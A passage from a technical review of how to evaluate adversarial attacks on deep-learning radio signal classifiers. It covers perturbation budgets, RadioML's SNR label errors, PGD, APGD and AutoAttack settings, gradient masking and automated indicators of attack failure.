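The ratio also depends on where in the receiver researchers measure it. In *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) converted the received samples into spectrograms, which record a signal's strength by time and frequency, and added the perturbation to those. Their PSR therefore appears to compare the powers of two spectrograms. Ma and colleagues (2025) also define the ratio on pre-processed signals. The researchers designed the spectrogram to stay the same when the channel changes the signal, so it cannot be a linear function of the I/Q samples, and no fixed number of decibels converts a PSR measured on it into one at the antenna.

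A stated budget can also differ from the perturbation that the code produces. The 2023 paper's pseudocode for its iterative attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), clips the result to within the step size α of the clean signal instead of the stated budget ε. This is probably a misprint, since the group ran the attack from a standard software library, but someone who implemented the pseudocode literally would run a much weaker attack. Measuring the PSR of the finished perturbations would reveal the difference.

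### Input limits borrowed from images

Pixel values often run from 0 to 1, so attack code for images commonly clips its output to that range. I and Q values can be negative, and clipping them to the same range sets every negative value to zero, which removes about half the power of a signal with symmetric values. The clipping alone therefore produces a PSR of about −3 dB or more, whatever budget the evaluator chose, and the model's accuracy may collapse for reasons unrelated to the attack.

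Rescaling the data to between 0 and 1 avoids the clipping but changes the budget. Suppose the I and Q values of a signal with unit mean power run from −3 to 3. Adding 3 and dividing by 6 fits them into the range, and an L-infinity budget of 0.1 on the new scale then allows changes of 0.6 on the original one. The maximum PSR is therefore −1.4 dB, but an evaluator who calculates it from the rescaled values will get −14 dB, because the shift adds a constant that counts as signal power.

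Evaluators can fix this by basing any limits on the receiver's real range, such as the largest positive and negative values its converter can record, and by converting the perturbation budget whenever they rescale the data.

### The SNR labels in RadioML

Evaluators often take the SNR from a dataset's labels when they calculate a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR). The SNR labels in RadioML 2016.10a, the dataset used in many of the attacks on VT-CNN2, range from −20 to 18 dB, but they are wrong. For a signal of unit power, the noise should have a standard deviation of 10^(−SNR/20). The code that generated the dataset uses 10^(−SNR/10), which doubles the SNR in decibels. A signal labelled 10 dB has a true SNR of about 20 dB, and one labelled −10 dB has a true SNR of about −20 dB.

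Since PNR = PSR + SNR, the error in the PNR equals the label. If Sadeghi and Larsson relied on the labels, a perturbation that they plotted at the noise level for signals labelled 10 dB was actually ten times as powerful as the noise. The same would apply to Kim and colleagues' results at 10 dB. The networks would be just as fragile, because the PSR does not depend on the noise label, but the claim that the perturbations are hidden in the noise would be weaker.

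The dataset has other faults. Its simulated fading barely changes over time, and its wideband FM and AM-DSB signals carry the nearly silent opening of an audio recording. In *BiLSTM and Attention-Based Modulation Classification of Realistic Wireless Signals*, Udaiwal, Baishya and colleagues (2024) cite the dataset's errors and ad hoc parameter choices as reasons for using RML22, a corrected replacement.

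DeepSig, which published the RadioML datasets, described the later 2018.01A version as "heavily validated". Its generating code is not available, so outsiders cannot check the code for the same mistake and would have to estimate the noise from the recordings. DeepSig now offers its early datasets for historical and educational use, and recommends that researchers create their own from real data.

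Even if their SNRs are correct, two evaluations with the same SNR, PSR and PNR can start from very different tasks. Burns and colleagues compared signals from two software packages, GNU Radio and MATLAB, with GNU Radio signals sent between two real radios. At 0 dB, a convolutional network correctly classified 100% of the GNU Radio signals, 67% of the MATLAB signals and 83% of the over-the-air signals. When noise was added through GNU Radio's channel simulator, the researchers' networks still exceeded 95% accuracy at −40 dB, because the networks had learned to recognise the simulator's distortions.

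### Is a perturbation below the noise imperceptible?

In image research, a perturbation is imperceptible if a person cannot see it. For radio, Sadeghi and Larsson proposed calling a perturbation "(quasi) imperceptible" to the receiver if its perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is at most 1, or 0 dB. Such a perturbation is no stronger than the noise the receiver already has to tolerate.

The criterion is easy to calculate, but it does not take the signal into account. At an SNR of −10 dB, a perturbation ten times as powerful as the signal meets it. At the 70 dB of Ma and colleagues' recordings, a perturbation fails it if its power exceeds a ten-millionth of the signal's. Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation halved VT-CNN2's accuracy at a PSR of −10 dB. By their criterion, a perturbation of that size is imperceptible at an SNR of 0 dB but perceptible at 18 dB.

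A receiver can also detect perturbations weaker than the noise. At a PNR of 0 dB, the perturbation doubles the total unwanted power, so a receiver that monitors its noise level would measure a rise of 3 dB. At −10 dB the rise is 10%, which is hard to detect in a single signal of 128 samples because the measured noise power varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 9%. Averaging over 100 signals reduces that variation to about 0.9%, so the same rise is easy to detect, provided that the normal noise level is stable and the receiver can separate noise from signal.

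Universal perturbations are even easier to detect because the attacker repeats the same waveform. A defender who knows the waveform can correlate the received samples with it, which adds up the perturbation coherently while the noise partly cancels. Over 128 samples this gains 21 dB, so a perturbation 10 dB below the noise produces a peak 11 dB above it. This assumes the defender has already removed the legitimate signal.

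PNR is also a poor guide to how much damage an attack does. In a 2023 paper, Ma and colleagues held the PSR at −40 dB and added noise to the recordings. In tests with a GRU, a type of recurrent network, PGD caused 91.3% of packets to be misclassified at an SNR of 20 dB but only 42.2% at 50 dB. If both ratios refer to the same data, the PNR rose from −20 to +10 dB while the success rate fell by more than half. The added noise may have moved signals closer to a decision boundary, or caused some of the errors by itself. Readers need the PSR and the SNR separately, along with the accuracy under noise alone.

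### Bit errors, spectral masks and detectors

A more useful limit is based on what the attacker must avoid disturbing. A sender who wants to hide the modulation from an eavesdropper must avoid disturbing the message. In *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019) therefore bounded the perturbation to keep the intended receiver's bit error rate (the share of message bits it decodes wrongly) low. Their receiver has no information about the perturbation and cannot subtract it.

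They also kept the total transmitted power fixed, so any power in the perturbation comes out of the signal. If the PSR is −10 dB and the perturbation affects the receiver like independent noise, the effective SNR falls from 20 dB to 9.5 dB on one link and from 10 dB to 6.8 dB on a noisier one. The cleaner link loses far more because the perturbation becomes its main source of interference.

By the same reasoning, a PNR of 0 dB doubles the unwanted power and lowers the effective SNR by 3 dB. For uncoded QPSK at an SNR of 10 dB per symbol, the bit error rate would rise from about 0.08% to 1.3%, a factor of 16. A perturbation that meets Sadeghi and Larsson's criterion can therefore have a large effect on communication, although error-correcting codes may remove the added errors.

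Keeping the perturbation small limits the bit error rate only indirectly. Hameed and colleagues therefore also include the bit error rate in the objective, in a weighted combination with the eavesdropper's loss, to favour perturbations that confuse the classifier but leave the message intact. An outside attacker who does not care about the message has no such constraint, and imposing one would make the evaluation too lenient.

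A spectral mask limits the power that a transmitter may emit at each frequency, especially outside its own channel. PSR adds up power over all frequencies, so it doesn't show whether a perturbation violates the mask. If a signal fills one eighth of the recorded bandwidth and a perturbation with a PSR of −20 dB is spread evenly over the whole band, the perturbation's power per hertz outside the channel is 29 dB below the signal's power per hertz inside it. If the mask requires 40 dB, the transmission exceeds the limit by 11 dB. A receiver's channel filter would also remove most of that perturbation before it reached the classifier.

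Whether a perturbation is detectable depends on the detector. Tian and colleagues describe earlier work that checked a network's answer against traditional signal features, such as the ratio of peak to average power. Two perturbations with the same PSR can change this ratio by different amounts, depending on whether they add to the signal's peaks. An evaluator who calls a perturbation undetectable should therefore name the detector and give its detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate.

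### What speech and heart recordings use instead

In speech, the usual observer is a human listener. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, measured a perturbation's loudness relative to the recording by comparing the largest sample value of each in decibels. This measure resembles PSR but is a ratio of peaks. A single-sample click and a one-second tone with the same peak get the same score, although the tone has thousands of times as much energy.

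A loud sound also makes quieter ones at nearby frequencies harder to hear, an effect known as psychoacoustic masking. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used a model of this effect to calculate a masking threshold for each frequency in each short stretch of speech. They first found a perturbation that produced the chosen transcription, then reduced the parts that rose above the threshold while keeping the transcription. Because the permitted power varies with the speech, no single PSR can express the limit.

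Doctors read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, by the shape of its trace. Han, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, found that ordinary gradient attacks left jagged steps that do not look physiological. They smoothed the perturbation with Gaussian filters before adding it to the recording, and optimised it with the filters in place. A jagged perturbation and a smooth one may have equal power but look very different to a cardiologist.

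A smooth perturbation to an ECG could still change the correct diagnosis. A bump in the wrong place could imitate a sign of disease, and a cardiologist might then agree with the model's changed answer. ECG evaluations therefore need experts to confirm that the perturbed traces still support the original diagnosis.

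## Choosing attacks and running them until they converge

After fixing the budget, an evaluator searches for harmful perturbations within it. Most searches follow the gradient of a loss L, which grows as the model's confidence in the true label y falls. Fixed-budget attacks look for the highest loss among perturbations of size ε or less. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The evaluator can also compute robust accuracy from minimum-norm attacks by counting a correctly classified signal as robust if the smallest perturbation found is larger than ε.

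### From one gradient step to many

With an L-infinity budget, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

If the loss were linear in the input, this single step would find its maximum. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, so the gradient at the clean signal can be a poor guide to the loss at distance ε.

Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM's inventors proposed it to show how close networks are to linear, not as a strong test. A network can also learn to resist FGSM without becoming robust. Training on FGSM perturbations may distort the loss around each clean signal so that the gradient there points in a useless direction. This is a form of gradient masking, in which gradients are missing or misleading although harmful perturbations exist. FGSM is still useful as a quick check, since a model that fails it is fragile.

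Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

P brings the result back within the budget. For an L-infinity budget it clips each value of the perturbation to between −ε and ε. For an L2 budget it scales the whole perturbation down to norm ε, and the step follows the normalised gradient instead of its sign. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, while the basic iterative method (BIM) starts from the clean signal and is otherwise the same. The momentum iterative method (MIM) also remembers earlier gradients:

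gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇L(xₖ) / ‖∇L(xₖ)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁))

The memory steadies the search where successive gradients point back and forth.

*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues, 2025) gives the PGD and MIM formulas with the gradient taken at the original signal x instead of at the current iterate xₖ. This is probably shorthand. Code that followed the formulas literally would step in the same direction every time and, if it started from the clean signal, end at the FGSM perturbation.

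Carlini and colleagues advise against running many nearly identical attacks, such as BIM and PGD. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* tests its modulation classifier with seven attacks, but three of them are PGD, BIM and MIM, with PGD and BIM each taking ten steps of ε/4. The defence did consistently worse against MIM than against the other two. The paper attributes this to momentum, which makes perturbations transfer better between models. The gap may also exist because PGD and BIM stopped before converging, and running them for 20, 40 and 100 steps would show whether MIM is still the stronger attack.

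### Searching for the smallest perturbation

DeepFool treats the network as linear at each step. Let z_k be the network's score for class k before it converts scores to probabilities. In the linear approximation, the boundary between the true class y and class k lies at an L2 distance of

|z_k − z_y| / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_y‖₂

The attack moves to the nearest such boundary, recomputes the distances and stops once the label changes. It is fast and gives a rough estimate of how close the boundary is, but it may miss a closer one because it stops at the first boundary it crosses.

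The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack is slower and usually more precise. In its untargeted form it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k, −κ)

with the scores taken at x + δ. The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second pushes a wrong class above the true one by a margin κ. If c is too small, the label does not change. If it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than it needs to be. The attack therefore repeats the optimisation for several values of c. Carlini and colleagues recommend C&W as a starting point for L2 budgets and PGD for L-infinity budgets.

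In this kind of problem, Owfi and colleagues and the JiT paper both limit every input value to between 0 and 1, a range used for images that does not suit I/Q samples.

### Letting the attack set its own step size

A PGD step that is too small leaves the search near its starting point, while one that is too large makes it jump back and forth. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated the choice. Their attack, Auto-PGD (APGD), works as follows:

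1. Start with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole budget, and add some momentum.
2. At set checkpoints, count how many steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% did, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there.
4. After halving, resume from the best point found so far.

With APGD, the evaluator sets only the number of iterations. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 image classifiers. The six versions used three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. Using cross-entropy, the usual training loss, APGD found a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models.

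With cross-entropy loss, Croce and Hein measured an average robust accuracy of 54.8% under the most successful version of PGD and 54.0% under APGD. Changing APGD's loss made a bigger difference, lowering the average to 48.5%.

Cross-entropy fails when a model is very confident. Its gradient is a sum of terms weighted by 1 − p_y and by the probabilities of the wrong classes. If p_y, the probability of the true class, rounds to 1, the whole gradient rounds to zero. A model can reach that state just by multiplying all its scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is

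DLR = −(z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged.

Aiming at one wrong class at a time also helps. An untargeted attack has an easier goal because any wrong class will do, but its gradient search may settle on an unpromising one. The targeted version of APGD with DLR beat the untargeted version on nearly every photograph classifier that Croce and Hein tested, in one case by 12.5 percentage points. The targeted formula needs at least four classes because it uses the fourth-highest score. It therefore works for a fingerprinting network with four radios but not for a detector with two outputs, where the difference between the two scores is a suitable substitute.

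### AutoAttack and its standard settings

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a fixed test called AutoAttack.

| Part | What it searches for | Standard setting |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong label | 100 iterations |
| APGD with targeted DLR | One wrong label at a time | 9 labels, 100 iterations each |
| FAB, targeted | Smallest perturbation that crosses a boundary | 9 labels, 100 iterations each |
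| Square | Any wrong label, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

FAB (fast adaptive boundary) resembles DeepFool, but it pulls each new point back towards the original signal and keeps the closest adversarial example it finds. The Square attack changes randomly chosen square patches of the image, keeps a change if it improves the loss, and shrinks the patches as it proceeds.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published image models without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible test.

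The standard settings allow up to 1,900 gradient iterations per input before Square begins. The JiT paper lists AutoAttack with ten iterations. If that number applies to each run, the total falls to 190. With 100 iterations, APGD's checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With ten, the same formula puts them at 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. From the fifth iteration onwards, a single step that fails to raise the loss halves the step size, so the search has almost no time to explore.

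A ten-iteration result reported as AutoAttack is therefore not comparable with a standard AutoAttack result. Ten iterations are enough if they reduce the model's accuracy to almost zero, but if accuracy stays high, readers need the full run before they can credit the defence.

Even the standard version needs changes for radio. An array of I/Q samples is only two values wide, so the evaluator has to replace Square's patches, perhaps with runs of consecutive samples. APGD targets the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the clean signal, which leaves out one wrong label in an 11-modulation task and 14 in a 24-modulation task. This selection is sensible but may miss some successful attacks.

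### A procedure and a convergence table

An evaluator can build up the search in this order:

1. Run a white-box attack, such as PGD, on the model.
2. Vary the step size over a wide range, for example from 2ε down to ε/50.
3. Double the number of iterations until robust accuracy stops falling.
4. Repeat the attack from several random starting points and keep every success.
5. Change the loss, and try targeted versions.
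6. Add an attack that uses no gradients.

The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate the second and third steps for a model with 90% clean accuracy. Each cell gives the robust accuracy when the attack uses a single starting point.

| Iterations | Step ε/50 | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 55% | 49% | 58% |
| 20 | 66% | 48% | 45% | 57% |
| 40 | 52% | 44% | 43% | 57% |
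| 80 | 45% | 42% | 42% | 57% |
| 160 | 42% | 41% | 42% | 57% |
| 320 | 41% | 41% | 42% | 57% |

Ten steps of ε/50 cover at most a fifth of the distance from the clean signal to the edge of the budget, which explains the 78%. The last column stops falling almost immediately, but it stays at 57% because the steps are too large for the attack to settle. An evaluator who tried only that step size would see a plateau and overestimate robustness by at least 16 points.

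Once an attack plateaus, continuing the same search will not help, but a different search might. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes, and at every step size it levelled off at a lower loss than APGD reached. The procedure therefore continues after the figures in the table stop changing. In this example, ten random starts might lower the 41% to 38%, and targeted DLR might lower it to 33%. If Square then causes no further misclassifications, 33% is the figure to report.

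Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on common image datasets generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, though one published case needed a million. They suggest at least ten random starts. These numbers may not hold for I/Q samples, so each signal study has to find its own. The attack should run until it converges even if a live attacker may not have time for so many steps, because the purpose is to find the model's worst case.

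Gradient-free attacks need far more evaluations than gradient-based ones. The JiT paper runs a gradient-free attack, NES, with a population of 30 for 50 steps. In tests by Uesato and colleagues, NES needed thousands of estimates per step to show that an image model had no robustness. The tasks differ, but a population of 30 is probably too small for a failed NES attack to count as evidence of robustness.

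### The worst case per signal

Suppose a model classifies ten signals correctly without an attack. Attack A fools it on signals 1 to 5, and attack B fools it on signals 4 to 8. Robust accuracy is 50% against each attack alone but 20% against both, because the model classifies only signals 9 and 10 correctly under both attacks.

A signal counts as robust only if every attack failed on it, and all the attacks must use the same budget. Averaging the two results, or taking the lower one, gives 50% and hides most of the weakness. Even the signal-by-signal count gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a third attack might succeed on signal 9.

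Croce and Hein's results show how much this can matter. These are four of the image defences they tested, with the robust accuracy left by each part of AutoAttack:

| Defence | Original claim | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | Worst case per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| 2 | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
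| 3 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

Combining the attacks gained almost nothing over the best single attack on the first defence, and about two points on the second and third. It helped more by protecting against choosing the wrong attack, because FAB failed completely on the third defence and APGD with cross-entropy barely affected the fourth.

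To calculate the worst case, evaluators must save the outcome for each signal instead of only the percentages. They should also save the best perturbation found at any point in a run, since many implementations return the last one even if an earlier one worked.

### Transfer attacks, universal attacks and attacks used in training

A transfer attack can succeed against a model with masked gradients because it uses the gradients of another model, the substitute. Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute that is as similar to the defended model as possible and trained on the same data. The undefended version of the same network is a good choice, and attacking several substitutes at once works better. Even then, a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, as Uesato and colleagues showed by retesting defences.

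High accuracy under a universal attack supports only a claim about attackers who cannot see the next signal in advance. That claim also depends on how the evaluator searched for the perturbation. For example, Owfi and colleagues include an attack that derives a universal perturbation from principal component analysis, but an attacker who optimised the perturbation directly might find a more harmful one.

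Neither kind of attack can replace a white-box search, but the worst-case count should include both. They sometimes succeed where the white-box attack fails, as universal perturbations did in the Wi-Fi tests.

A model trained against one attack needs testing with others, because it may have learned to mask its gradients only from that attack. Owfi and colleagues note that AMC models trained on FGSM often remain vulnerable to C&W. The PGD test in the JiT paper uses the same number of steps and step rule as the comparison model's training. The test can therefore show how well that model resists the attack it was trained on, but it is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks.

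The paper's other tests support the same conclusion. In relative terms, its denoiser's robust accuracy was at least 20.58% higher than the comparison model's under PGD, and at least 39.72% higher under stronger attacks of types not used in training. The larger lead may mean that the comparison model had adapted to PGD. It may also reflect how effective each attack was against the denoiser.

### Reliability and cost of attack software

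Most evaluators take their attacks from software libraries, and two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers, five for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and four for the larger ImageNet collection. Each attack was allowed 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient.

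Each attack's "optimality" score measures how close its curve of robust accuracy against budget comes to the curve built from the best result any attack achieved on each image. A score of 100% means the two curves are the same. On CIFAR-10 with L-infinity budgets, APGD scored 97.5%, FGSM 62.9% and one version of DeepFool 46.8%. No attack reached 100%, which is another reason to combine them.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a short 2025 paper based on this benchmark, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues blame unreliable evaluations on inconsistent models and metrics, unchecked reimplementations and unequal computing budgets. Their main example is APGD, whose optimality on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, ART.

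In the full benchmark, this drop applies to L1 budgets, which limit the sum of absolute changes and are uncommon in radio. With L-infinity budgets, ART's version scored 77.5%. The L1 drop was also largely due to a setting that made ART restart the attack five times instead of once, which used up its 2,000 passes before it could try smaller perturbations. With no limit on passes, the extra restarts might have helped.

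The loss could matter just as much. On ImageNet with L2 budgets, APGD scored 36.2% in its original code, which used cross-entropy, and 95.9% in the AdvLib library, which used DLR. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash.

Attacks can use different amounts of computation for the same number of iterations. Some versions of C&W and FAB make two backward passes per iteration where one would do, and running a targeted attack against nine labels takes nine times as much computation as a single run. To compare attacks fairly, evaluators should therefore count forward and backward passes, including those used for restarts and for tuning settings such as c. When measuring a model's robustness, evaluators do not need to give every attack equal computation, and should give a weak attack more passes until it converges.

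In a second 2025 study, *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues examined which parts of AutoAttack are worth the computation. They added the four parts one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using three adversarially trained models and a fourth whose defence relies on masked gradients. The table gives attack success rates for L-infinity budgets, without random starts or averaging over random transformations. It also gives the average number of passes per image for two of the models.

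| Attacks run | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Masked model | Passes, model 1 | Passes, masked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% | 196 | 142 |
| + APGD, targeted | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% | 1,440 | 629 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% | 3,290 | 1,267 |
| + Square | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% | 6,683 | 1,818 |

FAB and Square used 78% of the passes on the first model and found nothing new, but Square raised the success rate on the masked model by almost 11 points. Melis and colleagues conclude that the two APGD attacks are enough for models that do not mask their gradients. However, an evaluator does not know in advance whether a new defence masks gradients. A safer way to save computing time is to run APGD first and pass only the surviving inputs to Square, as AutoAttack already does, and to leave out FAB if time is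 short.

Both studies used photographs, and Cinà and colleagues say that their benchmark leaves out other domains. The two studies' rankings may not hold for I/Q samples or channel estimates, which have different shapes and ranges. A signal researcher can first test a library's version of an attack on an undefended network, where a correct implementation with a large budget should succeed on almost every signal.

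## Checking whether an attack failed for the wrong reason

A gradient attack can run for hundreds of steps from many starting points and still miss harmful perturbations if the model masks its gradients. Masking makes gradient attacks less effective but doesn't make the model more robust.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image defences presented at one machine-learning conference as robust to white-box attacks. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. Attacks designed to get around the masking reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven and to 55% for the other.

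### How gradients become useless

Athalye and colleagues describe three forms of gradient masking: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. All their examples are image defences, but common receiver operations have the same mathematical properties and should cause the same problems.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, often because some step is not differentiable. A quantiser that rounds each sample to a multiple of q has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, yet a perturbation of 0.6q can move its output by a full q. A hard-decision demodulator, which chooses the nearest valid symbol, also has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

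Synchronisation can cause a less obvious error. Suppose a receiver finds the start of a packet from the highest correlation peak and cuts out the samples that follow. The gradient computed through those samples treats the starting position as fixed, so it doesn't guide the attack towards small perturbations that could move the peak and shift the whole window.

Athalye and colleagues proposed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) as a fix. The evaluator runs the real operation to compute the output, but uses the derivative of a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. For a quantiser or denoiser, whose output is close to its input, the substitute can return the input unchanged. A synchroniser or feature extractor needs a different approximation.

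Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices at test time, such as adding noise or shifting the signal. A gradient computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) corrects for this by averaging gradients over the random choices, the same method used to handle random radio channels.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur in long chains of computation, such as a denoiser that repeatedly processes its own output. If each of 30 passes halves the gradient, about a billionth of it remains. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign can still work until rounding errors determine the sign. Yu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point*, identifies such errors as a fundamental cause of failed gradient attacks. Athalye and colleagues address the problem by searching over a new variable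 that generates only signals the denoising loop would leave unchanged, so that the gradient can bypass the loop.

### Saturated outputs in undefended networks

Masking can also appear in a network that has no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained undefended networks to distinguish marked from blank bubbles on scanned ballots. For one marked bubble, a residual network gave the correct class a score of 49.2 and the wrong class −48.6. These scores give the wrong class a probability of about e^(−97.8), or 3 × 10⁻⁴³. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸, and the computed probability was exactly zero. The cross-entropy gradient was therefore also zero, so the attack could not change the image.

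The table shows the percent accuracy of two of their networks under APGD. The score-difference loss uses the two scores without converting them to probabilities.

| Network and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-20, score difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 49.2 | 0 | 45.3 |
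| VGG-16, score difference | 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |

At the largest budget, the attacker can set every pixel to any value, so the 64.4% and 45.3% cannot reflect real robustness. Signal classifiers that are very confident, perhaps at high SNR, could saturate in the same way. One line of code that prints the largest absolute value in the first gradient would reveal the problem.

### Results that a sound attack cannot produce

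If the search works properly, an attacker whose options include all of another's cannot do worse than that other attacker. Comparisons between the two need the same test signals throughout.

Accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy or rise as the perturbation budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation, including none.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) gives an example that breaks both rules. An image network trained on one-step FGSM perturbations scored 71.0% on clean images. Under FGSM, it scored 77.0% at a budget of 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255. The network had probably learned to recognise the pattern FGSM produces, since PGD reduced its accuracy to 0% at both budgets.

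With an unlimited budget, accuracy must fall to zero, not just to the level of random guessing, because the attacker can replace each signal with one from another class. For radio signals, quite a modest power budget can be enough to do this. To turn signal x into x′, the attacker adds x′ − x. If the two signals are uncorrelated and equally strong, this perturbation has twice the signal's power, a PSR of 3 dB. If the model classifies x′ correctly, an attack that still fails at that level has missed a perturbation the evaluator can construct by hand.

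Running an attack for more steps should not raise the model's accuracy. A 200-step run that begins with the same 100 steps as a shorter run finds everything the shorter run found, so a rise in accuracy suggests that the code discards earlier successes. This rule is less strict for APGD because its step sizes depend on the planned number of iterations. An iterative attack should also do at least as well as a one-step attack, and if it does not, it has probably become stuck.

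A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack should succeed at least as often. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two attacks on each input and examining the inputs on which only the black-box attack succeeds. They also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred inputs. If random search finds a success that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs improvement. Finding no such success does not show that the model is robust, because current gradient-free attacks do poorly against randomised defences.

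An ensemble of attacks succeeds on a signal if any of its attacks does, so the model's accuracy under the ensemble should not be higher than under any one of those attacks alone. If it is higher, the evaluator has probably used different signals, budgets or settings, or lost some successes when combining the results.

### Six indicators of attack failure

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned several of these checks into automated tests, called indicators. Each indicator is either on or off for a given input.

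| Indicator | When it turns on | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA, or calculate the loss from the scores |
| Unstable predictions | V ≥ 10% | Average the gradient with EOT |
| Silent success | The returned point fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | D ≥ 1% | Use more steps or a larger step size |
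| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools the substitute but not the defended model | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

V measures how much the loss varies very close to the input:

V = min{ 1, (1/s) Σᵢ |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀| }

L₀ is the loss at the input, and L₁ to Lₛ are the losses at s = 100 random neighbours within a radius of 0.001. In Pintor and colleagues' tests, V averaged at least 0.4 for the two models with noisy gradients and at most about 0.03 for the others, so any threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 would have separated them.

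D measures how much the attack was still improving at the end:

D = |B(n) − B(n − k)| / (max B − min B)

B(i) is the best loss found by step i, n is the number of steps, and k = 10. The attack counts as converged if the last ten steps contributed less than 1% of the total improvement.

Evaluators run the first two indicators on about ten inputs and fix any faults before starting the full attack. They then check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If they find none of these and the attack still fails, they rerun it without the budget.

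Pintor and colleagues chose the sampling radius r to match the attack's step size on pixels between 0 and 1, so I/Q data on another scale needs another radius. They describe drawing neighbours from a ball of radius r in the text, but from a cube with sides of length r in the pseudocode. For a short radio signal of 256 numbers, a typical point in that cube is about 4.6r from the centre, so the two versions can give different values of V.

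With k = 10, any improvement in a ten-step attack's loss triggers the convergence indicator, because the last ten steps are the whole run. Torchattacks, a widely used Python library, runs PGD for ten steps by default.

A low D shows only that the search has stopped improving, so an attack can still pass if its steps are too large or it has entered a loop. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) describe thousands of PGD iterations as the recommended practice for images. They save computation by stopping the attack once the search repeats itself.

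### Repairing seven published evaluations

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original attacks on seven image defences, using 100 test images for each, and then fixed the faults they had found using the indicators. The table shows robust accuracy, with two standard versions of APGD for comparison.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
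| Distillation, which saturates the output | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in each layer | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
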